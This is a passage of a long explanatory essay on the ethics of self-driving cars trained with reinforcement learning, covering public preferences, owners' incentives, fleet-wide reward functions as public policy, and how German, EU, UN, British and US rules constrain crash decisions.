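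The 90.3% figure is the highest point on a curve recorded during training, and it probably averages many practice decisions. It cannot be a score on the 40 test cases, where 36 correct answers would give 90% and 37 would give 92.5%, and no whole number of the 160 training scenarios or of all 200 gives 90.3% either. Comparing it with 42.5% therefore sets one system's best training result against the other's test result. The test result is also imprecise, since with only 40 cases the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 29% to 58%.

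Removing the feedback probably helped, because the training curve with feedback levelled off near 50%. This shows that something went wrong in the feedback stage, but not what. Two easy checks would narrow it down. Mbrice and colleagues could report how often the raters preferred a left swerve when they saw one. They could also mirror every scenario and its ratings, so that left becomes right, and train again. If the system then never swerved right, the cause would be in the scenarios or the ratings, whereas if it still never swerved left, the cause would be in the training.

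### Whether a popular answer is a right one

With better surveys and more raters, a designer would know more accurately what people prefer, but *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that this cannot show what a car ought to do. The Moral Machine's data describes people's answers, and inferring "the machine should do this" directly from "people say they would do this" is a fallacy. LaCroix makes the same objection to using the data to test a car's ethics, since a perfect match with the survey would show only that the car agreed with people on average.

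LaCroix also describes how easily researchers slip from describing preferences to basing decisions on them. Awad said that the Moral Machine was meant only to describe preferences, yet the voting system uses the same data to automate decisions. A designer can make the same mistake without noticing, because in RLHF the description of what people prefer becomes the reward once training starts.

Some preferences are also bad guides. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that people may answer from personal desires and prejudices, and doubts that combining many such answers makes them ethical. In the Moral Machine experiment, for example, participants from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters over low-status ones more strongly. A car trained on those answers would put poor people in more danger in the places where they are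 already worst off.

There are good reasons to survey people's views, even if a survey cannot settle what is right. Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on an answer, it would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) adds that this research let societies debate the rules before the technology was widespread.

Designers also have a moral reason to consult the public. Self-driving cars put pedestrians and cyclists at risk without asking them, so those people have a claim to be heard. Legitimacy differs from acceptance, because people may accept a rule only because they never learn about it, and may reject one that was fairly made. Legitimacy requires that the people affected have a real say and get reasons for the decision. An online game with volunteer players does little to provide either, and Awad and colleagues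 hoped that it would prompt governments to organise inclusive consultations.

No choice of rule will win everyone's acceptance. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, a laboratory experiment with 34 people, participants rated a car's decision as much more acceptable when it matched their own. Where opinion is divided, as it is on age, any decision the car makes will therefore displease many people. Some may object to any decision by a machine. In both experiments in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025), which had 523 participants in total, people preferred to leave such decisions to human drivers. That is not possible in a driverless car, but its designers can explain in advance how it will behave and why.

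Surveys can show which rules designers will most need to explain to the public. A designer may have good reasons to ignore age, and official German guidance forbids using it. But Awad and colleagues expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children in a dilemma. A company that has not explained its rule by then will have to defend it to people who are just learning of it.

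## Why engineers cannot settle these choices alone

Even a company that explains its rule clearly may have had no right to choose it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which mathematics students first discuss what a self-driving car should optimise when a collision threatens. The students find the question reasonable, since some of them may one day write such a program. They then discuss whether mathematicians, a team of ethicists or lawmakers should decide.

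The argument for deciding through public policy has four premises:

1. Pedestrians and other drivers bear risks they never agreed to.
2. Carmakers and buyers gain from protecting the people inside the car.
3. One reward function controls a whole fleet, so it works like a rule for a city.
4. No technical test can show which trade-off is right.

### Risk without consent

Self-driving cars affect pedestrians who, unlike passengers, did not choose to be near one. An article in Fortune (2015) concluded that because the roads are public, these decisions belong to society. It proposed that each company have a review board, like those that oversee medical research, with members from the public, government, law and ethics. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, Patrick Lin suggests that whoever introduces a new risk to society should perhaps bear most of it. On that principle, a car could reasonably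 put a cyclist's safety above that of its occupants.

Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent. Societies accept this risk under rules such as driving tests and speed limits, which pedestrians can influence as voters. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to give people outside the car a say in the rules, but hardly a reason to ban the risk. A self-driving car that replaces a more dangerous human driver also arguably adds no new risk.

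Total risk can fall while some people's risk rises. Suppose that human-driven traffic in a town kills four car occupants and two pedestrians a year, and that self-driving traffic would kill one occupant and three pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from six to four, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. Pedestrians could reasonably object, even though the cars were safer overall. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that self-driving cars' ability to move risk from one road user to another has attracted regulators' attention.

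*Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) lists reasons for everyday driving decisions and matches each to the people it mainly concerns. A comfortable ride matters to occupants, extra distance where something blocks the view matters to other road users, and lower emissions matter to the general public. The designer is one of seven parties listed, so a designer who sets the reward weights alone also settles conflicts between the other six.

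### Why owners might choose selfish cars

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, expect the market to push carmakers towards protecting passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent. A simple game shows how this could leave everyone worse off. The table gives one owner's yearly risk of serious injury, in invented units.

| This owner's car | All other cars minimise total harm | All other cars protect their own occupants |
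|---|---|---|
| Minimises total harm | 4 | 7 |
| Protects its own occupants | 3 | 6 |

An owner is 1 unit safer in a car that protects its occupants, whatever other owners choose. But if all owners follow their own interest, each ends up with a risk of 6, compared with 4 if every car minimised total harm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good information doesn't solve it, because even an owner who is certain that everyone else has chosen a harm-minimising car is still safer in one that protects its occupants.

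Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller use this reasoning to argue for a mandatory ethics setting, a single rule for all cars that minimises harm, even if it sometimes sacrifices the car's own occupants. In their example, one car carries one person and another carries two, and each of the three people is equally likely to be in any seat. If everyone in one of the cars must die, a rule that minimises deaths saves the pair, so one person dies. Without the rule, the car that controls the outcome protects its own occupants. That car is equally likely to hold one person or two, so an average of 1.5 people die. Each person's chance of dying is therefore one in three with the rule and one in two without it, so all three should prefer the rule before they know which seat they will have.

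A charge on selfish settings could resolve the dilemma without a mandate. In the table, an owner's risk rises by 3 when all the other cars become selfish. If each car contributes equally to that rise, one selfish car saves its owner 1 unit and adds 3 units to everyone else's combined risk. Charging the owner more than that 1 unit is worth to them would remove the incentive to be selfish. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, which could have this effect if the premium reflected the harm to others. The game therefore supports some collective rule or price, but doesn't show that the government must dictate the setting.

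### Leaving the decision to the user

Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, thinks the decision belongs to the person in the car. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he describes the choice between hitting the child and hitting the wall as an end-of-life decision for that person. Doctors don't impose chemotherapy or resuscitation on patients who refuse it, and Millar thinks designers should show the same restraint because their technical skill gives them no moral authority over the user. He accepts that asking about every possible crash would be impractical, so he would require the user's input only where the moral stakes are serious enough.

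The medical comparison supports only half of this. A patient who refuses treatment risks their own life, whereas a user who tells the car to protect its occupants risks the child's. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to let an elderly driver choose to hit the wall, but a poor one for letting anyone choose to hit the child, who has no say in the setting. Even hitting the wall is difficult to permit if there are other passengers, and someone taking a ten-minute taxi ride has less claim to configure the car than its owner does.

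The "ethical knob" of Contissa and colleagues would put Millar's idea into practice. In its simple form it has three positions: altruistic, impartial and egoistic. In the continuous form, the user sets a weight x between 0 and 1 for the passenger's life, which leaves 1 − x for the life of someone outside. The car then swerves if

x × P(passenger dies if it swerves) < (1 − x) × P(pedestrian dies if it stays on course)

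| Weight on the passenger | Passenger's risk from swerving | Pedestrian's risk if the car stays on course | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 70% | Swerves |
| 0.60 | 50% | 70% | Stays on course |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | Stays on course |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | Stays on course |

The last setting gives the passenger's life 99 times the weight of the pedestrian's. In 100 such emergencies, cars on this setting would kill 100 pedestrians to save two passengers. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should allow this, and say that each legal system would have to limit how selfish a setting the user may choose. They would also hold the manufacturer liable for a knob that permits illegal settings.

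The knob also leaves some choices to the designer. If the car must hit either several pedestrians or one bystander, and the passenger is safe in both cases, the setting has no effect. Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths in that case, a rule the user has not chosen.

Part of the knob's appeal is legal. Drivers who kill to save their own lives can sometimes plead necessity, but programmers cannot, because they are in no danger. If users choose the setting, that defence may become available again. But Lin (2014) points out in *Here's a terrible idea* that users may then carry the responsibility alone. A company could benefit from this by offering a choice that few buyers understand.

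A stronger argument for personal settings is that a mandatory one may deter buyers. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a survey in Britain and Japan in which every fixed setting attracted fewer hypothetical buyers than a driverless car with no setting specified. If the cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that saves the most lives in each crash could therefore save fewer lives overall.

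Suppose that, in the game, owners of human-driven cars have a risk of 10. A self-driving car reduces its owner's risk by 4 if everyone chooses the selfish setting, and by 6 under the mandate. Leaving aside the effects on people who keep driving themselves, the mandate prevents more harm unless it deters more than a third of buyers. The survey cannot show whether it would, because respondents were not spending money, and naming any particular feature may discourage some buyers. Most of the Japanese respondents also wanted cars to give priority to pedestrians, which counts against the assumption that owners will be selfish.

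*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether mandatory or personal. This is impossible for a car trained with reinforcement learning, because the reward function affects which collision the car chooses even if nobody intended it to.

### Whether real risks have this shape

The game applies only if a selfish setting noticeably affects the owner's safety. Unavoidable collisions are probably too rare to have that effect, so it would have to come from ordinary driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that ordinary driving also involves the more serious moral choices, such as how hard to brake, how much distance to keep and how to pass a cyclist.

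Two sets of simulations of ordinary driving support different conclusions. In one, Tolksdorf and colleagues made their car count everyone's risk instead of only its own. Its own risk rose slightly, and the risk to other road users usually fell by more. If owners are in the deciding car about as often as in the other one, and the starting risks are similar, most of them would gain from a common rule, which is consistent with the game.

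In Geisslinger's results, the total harm to people in all the vehicles was 12.13 units with the selfish planner and 13.71 with the planner that combined several ethical rules. If every car used the same planner, owners would sometimes be in the deciding car and sometimes in the other one, so these totals are what matter to them. By this measure, people in cars would be safer if every car used the selfish planner. The benefits of the ethical planner went to pedestrians and cyclists.

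These numbers are small and come from simulated traffic that did not react, so they are not conclusive. But they suggest that Gogoll and Müller's appeal to owners' own interests may be weaker than it looks. A mandatory setting might leave owners who rarely walk or cycle worse off, and it would then have to be justified by fairness to people outside the car. That is a good justification, but a government that relies on it should not promise every owner a safer life.

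It is also unclear whether manufacturers favour occupants. According to the blog Ethics Alarms (2017), Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, said in 2016 that its cars would try hardest to avoid cyclists and pedestrians, then other moving things. The German site Autohub reports that Daimler denied accounts suggesting it had decided in favour of occupants, and said it would implement whatever was legal and socially accepted.

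A robotaxi company has weaker reasons than a private owner to favour the passenger. It may have to pay for injuries to people inside or outside the car, and it could lose its permit if one of its cars kills a pedestrian. When two of its own cars might collide, it has an interest in the safety of everyone in both. The premise about selfish incentives is therefore more convincing for privately owned cars than for fleets.

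### One reward function for a whole fleet

When a human driver passes a row of parked vans slightly too fast, nearly always nothing happens, but a fleet that does the same is statistically certain to hurt someone eventually. Suppose that 2,000 cars each pass 500 such rows a day, and that an engineer changes one number so that they pass at 50 km/h instead of 40. The change saves 1.8 seconds per row, or 500 hours a day across the fleet. If it also adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone at each row, it causes about one extra death every 1,000 days. A city council faces the same trade-off when it considers raising a speed limit, but it has to debate the change in public.

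A design choice doesn't become a matter for public policy just because it applies to every car of a given model. Engineers choose the brake pads, for example, while governments set the minimum braking standards that the engineers must meet. A collision penalty is more like a braking standard than a brake pad, because it determines how much danger is acceptable.

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, argue that specifying a reward function often amounts to making public policy. One of their reasons is that RL puts things that society governs in different ways on a single scale. Road authorities repair potholes, people mostly tolerate road rage as bad manners, and the criminal law punishes manslaughter. A reward function either assigns each of these a number, which the training algorithm can trade off against the others, or leaves it out, which amounts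 to giving it a weight of zero.

Their other main reason is that a large fleet can change the roads it drives on. They give the example of a junction with stop signs on all four roads, where drivers and pedestrians usually work out who goes first from eye contact, hand gestures and the occasional horn. Designers may train a car to use only its distance from other vehicles, because fewer inputs make learning easier. That car would not respond to a pedestrian who waves it on.

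This is a nuisance when there are only a few cars. If the fleet dominates the city, everyone else has to behave in ways the cars can process, and those who cannot may avoid the junction. Later versions of the software might then learn from traffic with fewer pedestrians and handle pedestrians even less well. Gilbert and colleagues call this exo-feedback, where the world outside the model changes in response to the system. Testing in a simulator with fixed pedestrian behaviour would not reveal it.

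Andrew Ng, who was on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, said that developers should work with government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate", instead of building cars that can cope with someone on a pogo stick. Critics argue that if the public has to adapt to a company's specification in this way, the roads are being privatised.

The history of jaywalking shows that a technology can change who a street is for without anyone voting on it. As cars spread in the twentieth century, people came to see pedestrians in the street as an obstacle to traffic, and pedestrians largely gave up control of a space they had shared. But governments made jaywalking an offence, which complicates the case for public policy. Public bodies can also side with a new technology, particularly if they depend on its makers for information.

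The way a fleet is introduced also affects who makes these choices. Gilbert and colleagues contrast a service run by the city, a group of startups that apply for particular districts, and one giant company that happens to be first. Even if the software were identical in all three cases, in the third the company alone would decide which unforeseen problems the public must tolerate while the system improves, such as extra wear on the roads its cars prefer. This is a forecast about a dominant fleet, without measurements from a real one. It applies less where several operators share the streets with many human drivers, although pedestrians there still cannot choose which company's cars they encounter.

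### What testing cannot decide

Engineers can reject some reward functions without any moral debate. One example is de Moura and colleagues' egalitarian formula, which in one case selected a manoeuvre that left everyone worse off than another would have. Another is a function that gives a higher reward for crashing halfway through a trip than for staying parked.

Testing cannot settle the remaining choices. In the earlier example of a car driving down a street at low, medium or high speed, each faster option had a higher return and a higher risk. More simulation would measure those differences more precisely, but it would not determine which speed is best. Gilbert and colleagues make a similar point about ablation studies, in which engineers remove one part of the reward function at a time and observe how behaviour changes. Such a study can show which parts matter, but may leave several workable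 reward functions that reflect different ideas of good driving.

Even the choice of mathematical method can favour one kind of behaviour. Roff gives the example of a system with conflicting goals, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. An engineer can program it to choose the option with the highest weighted total across the goals or one that is good enough on every goal, and the two methods may make the car drive differently.

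Neither companies nor governments can measure the right trade-off. A government's claim to decide depends on accountability. It can consult the people affected, give reasons, and change the rule if voters or courts reject it. An engineering team could consult people too, but those who disliked the result could not remove the team.

Gilbert and colleagues think a company would be mistaken to assume it can discover what a city wants by adjusting routes and prices and observing how people respond. The company's data doesn't cover everything that matters to people, and politics exists partly to work out what counts as a good outcome. Customers' choices are also a poor guide to the interests of people who aren't customers.

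### Values beyond the single journey

Roff's list of what society might want from self-driving cars begins with safety. US crashes kill more than 30,000 people a year, and over 40% of fatal crashes involve some combination of alcohol, drugs, distraction and tiredness. Roff estimates from these figures that universal use of self-driving cars could prevent at least 12,000 deaths a year. The estimate assumes that the cars would prevent all the deaths in those crashes and cause no new ones.

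Most of the other items on the list concern effects that cannot be seen in a single journey. Self-driving cars could give elderly and disabled people reliable transport. Shops could use them to deliver goods or bring customers in, but the benefit may go mainly to well-off people who live near prosperous shops. In "food deserts", where people on low incomes live far from a supermarket and have no transport, companies may see little profit in offering the service. Roff worries that the cars could then widen the gap between rich and poor.

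City planning raises similar issues. Optimists predict that car parks will become gardens. Others propose moving pedestrians onto overpasses, or even putting up electric fences to stop them crossing at street level. If shared vehicles become the norm because they are cheaper and cleaner, someone will have to decide whether to monitor passengers with cameras to prevent harassment and crime. More surveillance might make some passengers safer while reducing everyone's privacy.

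Engineers should not try to fit all of this into the reward function for driving. A car that brakes perfectly for pedestrians can still belong to a service that never visits poor districts. Cities can deal with that through permits, subsidies or service requirements, and with overpasses through planning decisions. Roff's list therefore supports a broader role for public policy than the rest of the argument does. Even if engineers found a collision penalty that everyone accepted, they would have settled only a small part of how the cars affect a city.

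### Expertise, liability and the cost of delay

One objection to public control is that regulators know much less than manufacturers. Gilbert and colleagues themselves say that choices about data in a citywide fleet are far beyond the expertise of traditional regulators. Official rules can also be too vague to use. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* points out that Germany's law forbids cars to weigh personal characteristics in an unavoidable collision, but leaves unclear whether breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic. Developers then have to interpret the law themselves.

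The objection is a good reason to keep regulators from writing reward functions. It is a weaker reason to keep them from limiting the resulting injuries. A building code, for example, can require a bridge to carry a certain load without specifying every bolt. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to become more like civil engineers, with qualifications that public authorities certify. Regulators would still need trustworthy data, which companies usually hold.

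Another objection is that liability and competition already discipline companies. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if it was not careless, which gives it a reason to protect pedestrians as well as passengers. How strong that reason is depends on what courts award. If a death cost the company $5 million (an invented figure), and it considered nothing else, it would accept about 2.3 times as much risk to save the same amount of time as a designer who used the official US value of $11.6 million. Where compensation depends on lost earnings, the company would also have more reason to be careful in rich districts than in poor ones.

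Under negligence rules, the injured person must also show that the company failed to prevent something foreseeable. Gilbert and colleagues expect this to be hard with RL, because the behaviour emerges from training rather than from written rules. This is one reason they want companies to publish what their systems optimise. Nobody can sue over a slightly higher risk that has not yet hurt them. Competition rewards companies for pleasing riders, and for protecting pedestrians only if riders care about them. Lawsuits and competition are both useful, but neither gives pedestrians a say beforehand.

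The most serious objection is that delay can lead to deaths. In Reason's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026), John Stossel cites data showing that Waymo's cars lead to far fewer claims for injury and property damage, and asks why some politicians oppose them. If the cars are safer, rules that keep them off the road also cause harm each year, although nobody can identify the victims.

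Roff estimates that self-driving cars would save 12,000 lives a year if everyone used them, so at 1% of US driving they would save 120. Suppose that regulators spend a year on a rule that makes the cars 5% less deadly. With 18,000 deaths a year remaining once everyone uses the cars, the rule would then save 900 lives annually. If writing it kept only the early 1% off the road and didn't affect later growth, the delay would lead to 120 additional deaths, which the rule would offset in about seven weeks of full use. If writing it delayed the technology's whole spread by a year, there would be up to 12,000 additional deaths, and offsetting those would take more than 13 years.

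How much harm a rule does depends heavily on whether the cars must wait for it. Regulators can avoid most of that harm by setting limits before the fleets grow large and letting cars that are already safer than human drivers keep driving in the meantime. The limits are still needed when cars are safe on average. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) accepts that a robotaxi may be safer than a human on an average road in normal conditions, but argues that it also needs clear rules for exceptional situations. A low average injury rate also doesn't show who is still being hurt, and pedestrians may want to know that before the cars are widespread.

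## What law and official guidance require

By December 2026, several governments had partly decided what a self-driving car may do in an unavoidable collision. The European Union and Germany have the strictest binding rules. A United Nations regulation may take effect in January 2027, Britain has a draft, and the United States has no federal regulation of automated driving. Germany's 2017 ethics rules, which anticipated much of this law, are advisory.

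The effect of a rule also depends on how a country allows cars onto its roads. In the EU, a public authority examines each type of vehicle before the maker may sell it, a procedure called type approval. In the United States, makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. A European authority can therefore ask how the software treats pedestrians before the car is sold.

### Germany's ethics rules and its 2021 law

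In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Its 14 members included a former constitutional judge, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules.

Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The rule also bars people who take part in creating traffic risks from sacrificing people who do not.

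The two statements about numbers seem to conflict, but they may apply at different times. A rule chosen before anyone knows who will be in which crash can lower everyone's risk, as in Gogoll and Müller's example of the two cars. Once the victims are identifiable, killing one person to save two sacrifices that person for the others. This distinction is harder to apply to software, because the program written in advance also makes the choice in the crash. A car whose reward function counts injuries will steer towards one person to avoid two. A designer who wanted to respect both statements could count injuries in ordinary driving and switch to another rule, such as braking in lane, when a collision becomes unavoidable.

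Under Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. This gives designers no instruction, so Rule 5 is more useful to them. Under Rule 5, cars should drive defensively and anticipate hazards, to prevent such situations and put vulnerable road users at as little risk as possible. This supports slowing down beside parked vans.

In August 2017 the German government adopted an action plan to implement the ethical rules for automated driving, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2021 parliament put a much shorter version of the rules into Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The car must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system has to choose between harms, it must give human life the highest priority. If it has to choose which person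 to endanger, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. The manufacturer must describe the system to the authorities and declare that it meets these conditions.

The act left out the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The omission matters because in 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner. One of its reasons was that the state may not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies to a private company whose software shifts risks between people. A carmaker whose software chooses the collision with fewer victims breaks no explicit clause of the act, but cannot be sure that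 a German court would accept this.

### The European Union's binding clauses

In 2020 an independent expert group advising the European Commission published 20 non-binding recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. The group doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash. It would consider that behaviour ethical if it followed from how the car distributes risk in all its driving, provided that this distribution made roads safer and treated different kinds of road users more equally. This approach suits RL because one driving policy covers both ordinary driving and emergencies.

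The binding text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and to cars that park themselves. Its requirements for emergencies include three clauses on sharing risk:

1. If the car cannot avoid a risk to one human life or another, its driving system must not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans".
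2. The protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside" it.
3. The car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

The word "should" makes the clause on vulnerability weaker than the other two. No clause mentions the number of people at risk.

The EU regulation on the type approval of automated driving systems requires the maker to give the approval authority a list of every input to the driving system and describe how each one affects the car's behaviour. The maker may keep its most sensitive safety analysis on its own premises, but the authority can inspect it there. The regulation doesn't require the maker to tell the public any of this. CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* describes a separate report that helps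 makers and authorities interpret the regulation.

The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the three clauses unchanged. It removed the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for self-parking cars but kept it for other driverless vehicles that rely on the small-series scheme. In exchange, a self-parking car must avoid every collision with anyone or anything that crosses its path. Such an absolute duty is feasible only because the car can crawl past the gaps between parked vehicles, where a few seconds' delay matters little. The manufacturer also specifies the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and so in effect proposes how small a child the duty covers.

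### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two texts with similar content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement on recognising each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China.

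Neither text yet binds a carmaker directly. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. Countries in the 1998 agreement must first decide whether to incorporate the other text into their own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. (NHTSA is the US road safety agency.)

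Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the main requirements of the draft Global Technical Regulation. The driving system must not cause a collision, and if one is unavoidable, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". This clause doesn't specify whose injuries count towards severity or how to combine them, so a car could satisfy it by minimising either total harm or the worst injury. The words "aim to" also mean that the driving system is only required to try to reduce severity.

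The rules depend mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. UNECE's drafting record, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), confirms that the drafters relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. It also describes a proposal to include animals in the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The answer could affect how a reward function treats a dog, although the German ethics rules already prioritize preventing human injury over preventing harm to animals.

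### Britain's draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make roads safer overall.

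The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft statement of ten principles. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), an insurance brokers' association, expects the government to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. Although the act is binding, the principles are not yet in force.

Under Principle 6, cars should minimise risk to occupants and other road users while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". This addresses the imaginary town where self-driving cars reduced total deaths but killed more pedestrians. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk by the overall level for occupants and other road users together, so those cars might pass its main test, but they could still fail its separate comparisons for particular traffic scenarios, such as pedestrians crossing. The British draft addresses this problem more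 directly but does not define "disproportionate".

Under Principle 7, self-driving cars should interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk. It mentions children, older adults and disabled people. The draft has no rule for choosing between victims. The government also left out a principle on explainability, which it thinks other parts of the regulatory system can handle better.

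### The United States, China and ISO 39003

Sidley reported in March 2026 that the United States had no federal regulation of automated driving systems and would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, so a clause like the EU's rule against subordinating people outside the car would need a measurable test before it could become a federal standard.

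In its voluntary 2016 policy on automated vehicles, the federal government asked makers to explain how their cars resolve ethical conflicts between safety, mobility and legality. It also asked them to develop the relevant algorithms openly, with input from passengers and vulnerable road users. The 2017 replacement dropped ethics. State rules mostly concern permits, insurance and traffic law. California, for example, has long required makers to certify that their cars will obey the vehicle code, except where breaking it makes the occupants or other road users safer. That exception gives no guidance for cases where breaking the code would help one group and endanger the other.

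In 2025, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published ethics guidelines for research and development in driving automation. The guidelines are advice to developers, and binding requirements come through technical regulation. According to UNECE, China's representative at the UN forum described a national regulation based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

ISO 39003, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization, is voluntary guidance on ethical considerations in the safety of autonomous vehicles. It covers what makers should consider during design but does not prescribe the outcome of any ethical decision, so a company could follow it and still build a car that puts its passengers first.

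The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | May the car weigh personal characteristics? | May it count people? | May it favour occupants? | Must the maker disclose how it decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German ethics rules, 2017 | Advice | No | Not victim against victim, but general injury reduction may be justifiable | Not by sacrificing uninvolved people | Programming guidance should be public |
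| German Road Traffic Act, Section 1e | Binding | Not between human lives | No clause | No clause | To the authorities |
| EU expert group, 2020 | Advice | No fixed crash rule | No fixed crash rule | Should protect vulnerable users better | Recommends less opaque algorithms |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Not between human lives | No clause | No | To the authority only |
| UN rules, 2026 | Not yet in force | Not covered by the collision clause | Not covered by the collision clause | Not covered by the collision clause | Safety case for the authority |
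| British draft principles, 2026 | Draft | No crash rule | No clause | No disproportionate rise in any group's risk | Left to other rules |
| US federal law | No regulation of automated driving | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| ISO 39003, 2023 | Voluntary | Left to the maker | Left to the maker | Left to the maker | No duty |

### Removing age from the decision

Removing age from a car's inputs may not be enough to comply with the ban on weighing age, because other inputs can reveal it. Removal is straightforward for a planner like Geisslinger's, which works from a list of road users and their positions, speeds and types, but even there the height of a detected outline often distinguishes a child from an adult. An end-to-end network has no age input to remove, and its cameras record height, gait, school bags and walking sticks, any of which can act as a proxy for age.

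Deleting every proxy would also make the car more dangerous for children, who are more likely to run out without looking. The EU regulation requires special attention to "children and prams" in car parks, and its ban on weighting applies only when the car must endanger one life or another. A designer can therefore let the software use age to predict how a person will move, as long as age doesn't affect how heavily it weighs an injury to that person.

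In a system with separate parts, the prediction network could use the whole image but pass on only probable paths. The risk calculation would receive each person's probability of being hit, the impact speed, and whether they are on foot, on a bicycle or in a vehicle. It would have no direct information about age or sex. An end-to-end network has no such separation, so its designers would have to rely more on testing.

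Estimates of harm are harder to deal with because an elderly pedestrian is more likely than a young adult to die in the same impact. If the harm formula included this, a car that had to hit one of them would tend to hit the younger person. One could defend that as accounting for vulnerability or condemn it as weighting by age, and the regulation doesn't settle which is correct. The cautious choice is to base vulnerability on how someone is travelling and leave out personal traits, as Geisslinger and colleagues do.

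The ban also limits how designers may use public preferences. A reward function trained on answers like those in the Moral Machine would give a child's life more weight than an old person's. Even with wide public support, using it unchanged in an emergency would conflict with German and EU law.

It is unclear whether the responsibility rule, which gives less weight to people who caused the danger, is legal, because both the German act and EU law are ambiguous about whether breaking a traffic rule counts as a personal characteristic. The German commission's examples are all traits rather than conduct, which suggests that breaking a rule does not count, but a designer would be wise to get the authority's view in writing.

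### Limiting priority for occupants

The EU clause on occupants can be expressed as a limit on the "ethical knob" of Contissa and colleagues. If the car may not subordinate people outside it to its passenger, the passenger's weight must be no more than 0.5, the setting at which both lives count equally. A maker could still offer settings from 0 to 0.5, but a setting near 0 might not comply with the requirement that the car also minimise risk to its occupants. The selfish version of Li and Okhrin's system, whose risk cost ignores everyone outside the car, would be hard to defend under this clause.

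The regulation appears to allow braking in a straight line, even though this can favour the passenger, as in the tunnel problem. It gives "prioritising braking over an alternative manoeuvre" as an example of a strategy that a maker may use when it can no longer guarantee avoiding a collision. The maker must demonstrate that the strategy makes both occupants and other road users safer.

In the earlier example with a pedestrian, a cyclist and a barrier, swerving towards the cyclist had the lowest total risk. The EU clauses do not clearly exclude that choice, but the German commission's rule on uninvolved people probably does, because the cyclist had no part in creating the danger.

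### The numbers in the EU regulation

For some emergencies, the European Commission set exact thresholds. If someone moves into the car's lane, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, meaning the distance divided by the closing speed, is longer than

v ÷ 2β + ρ + τ ÷ 2

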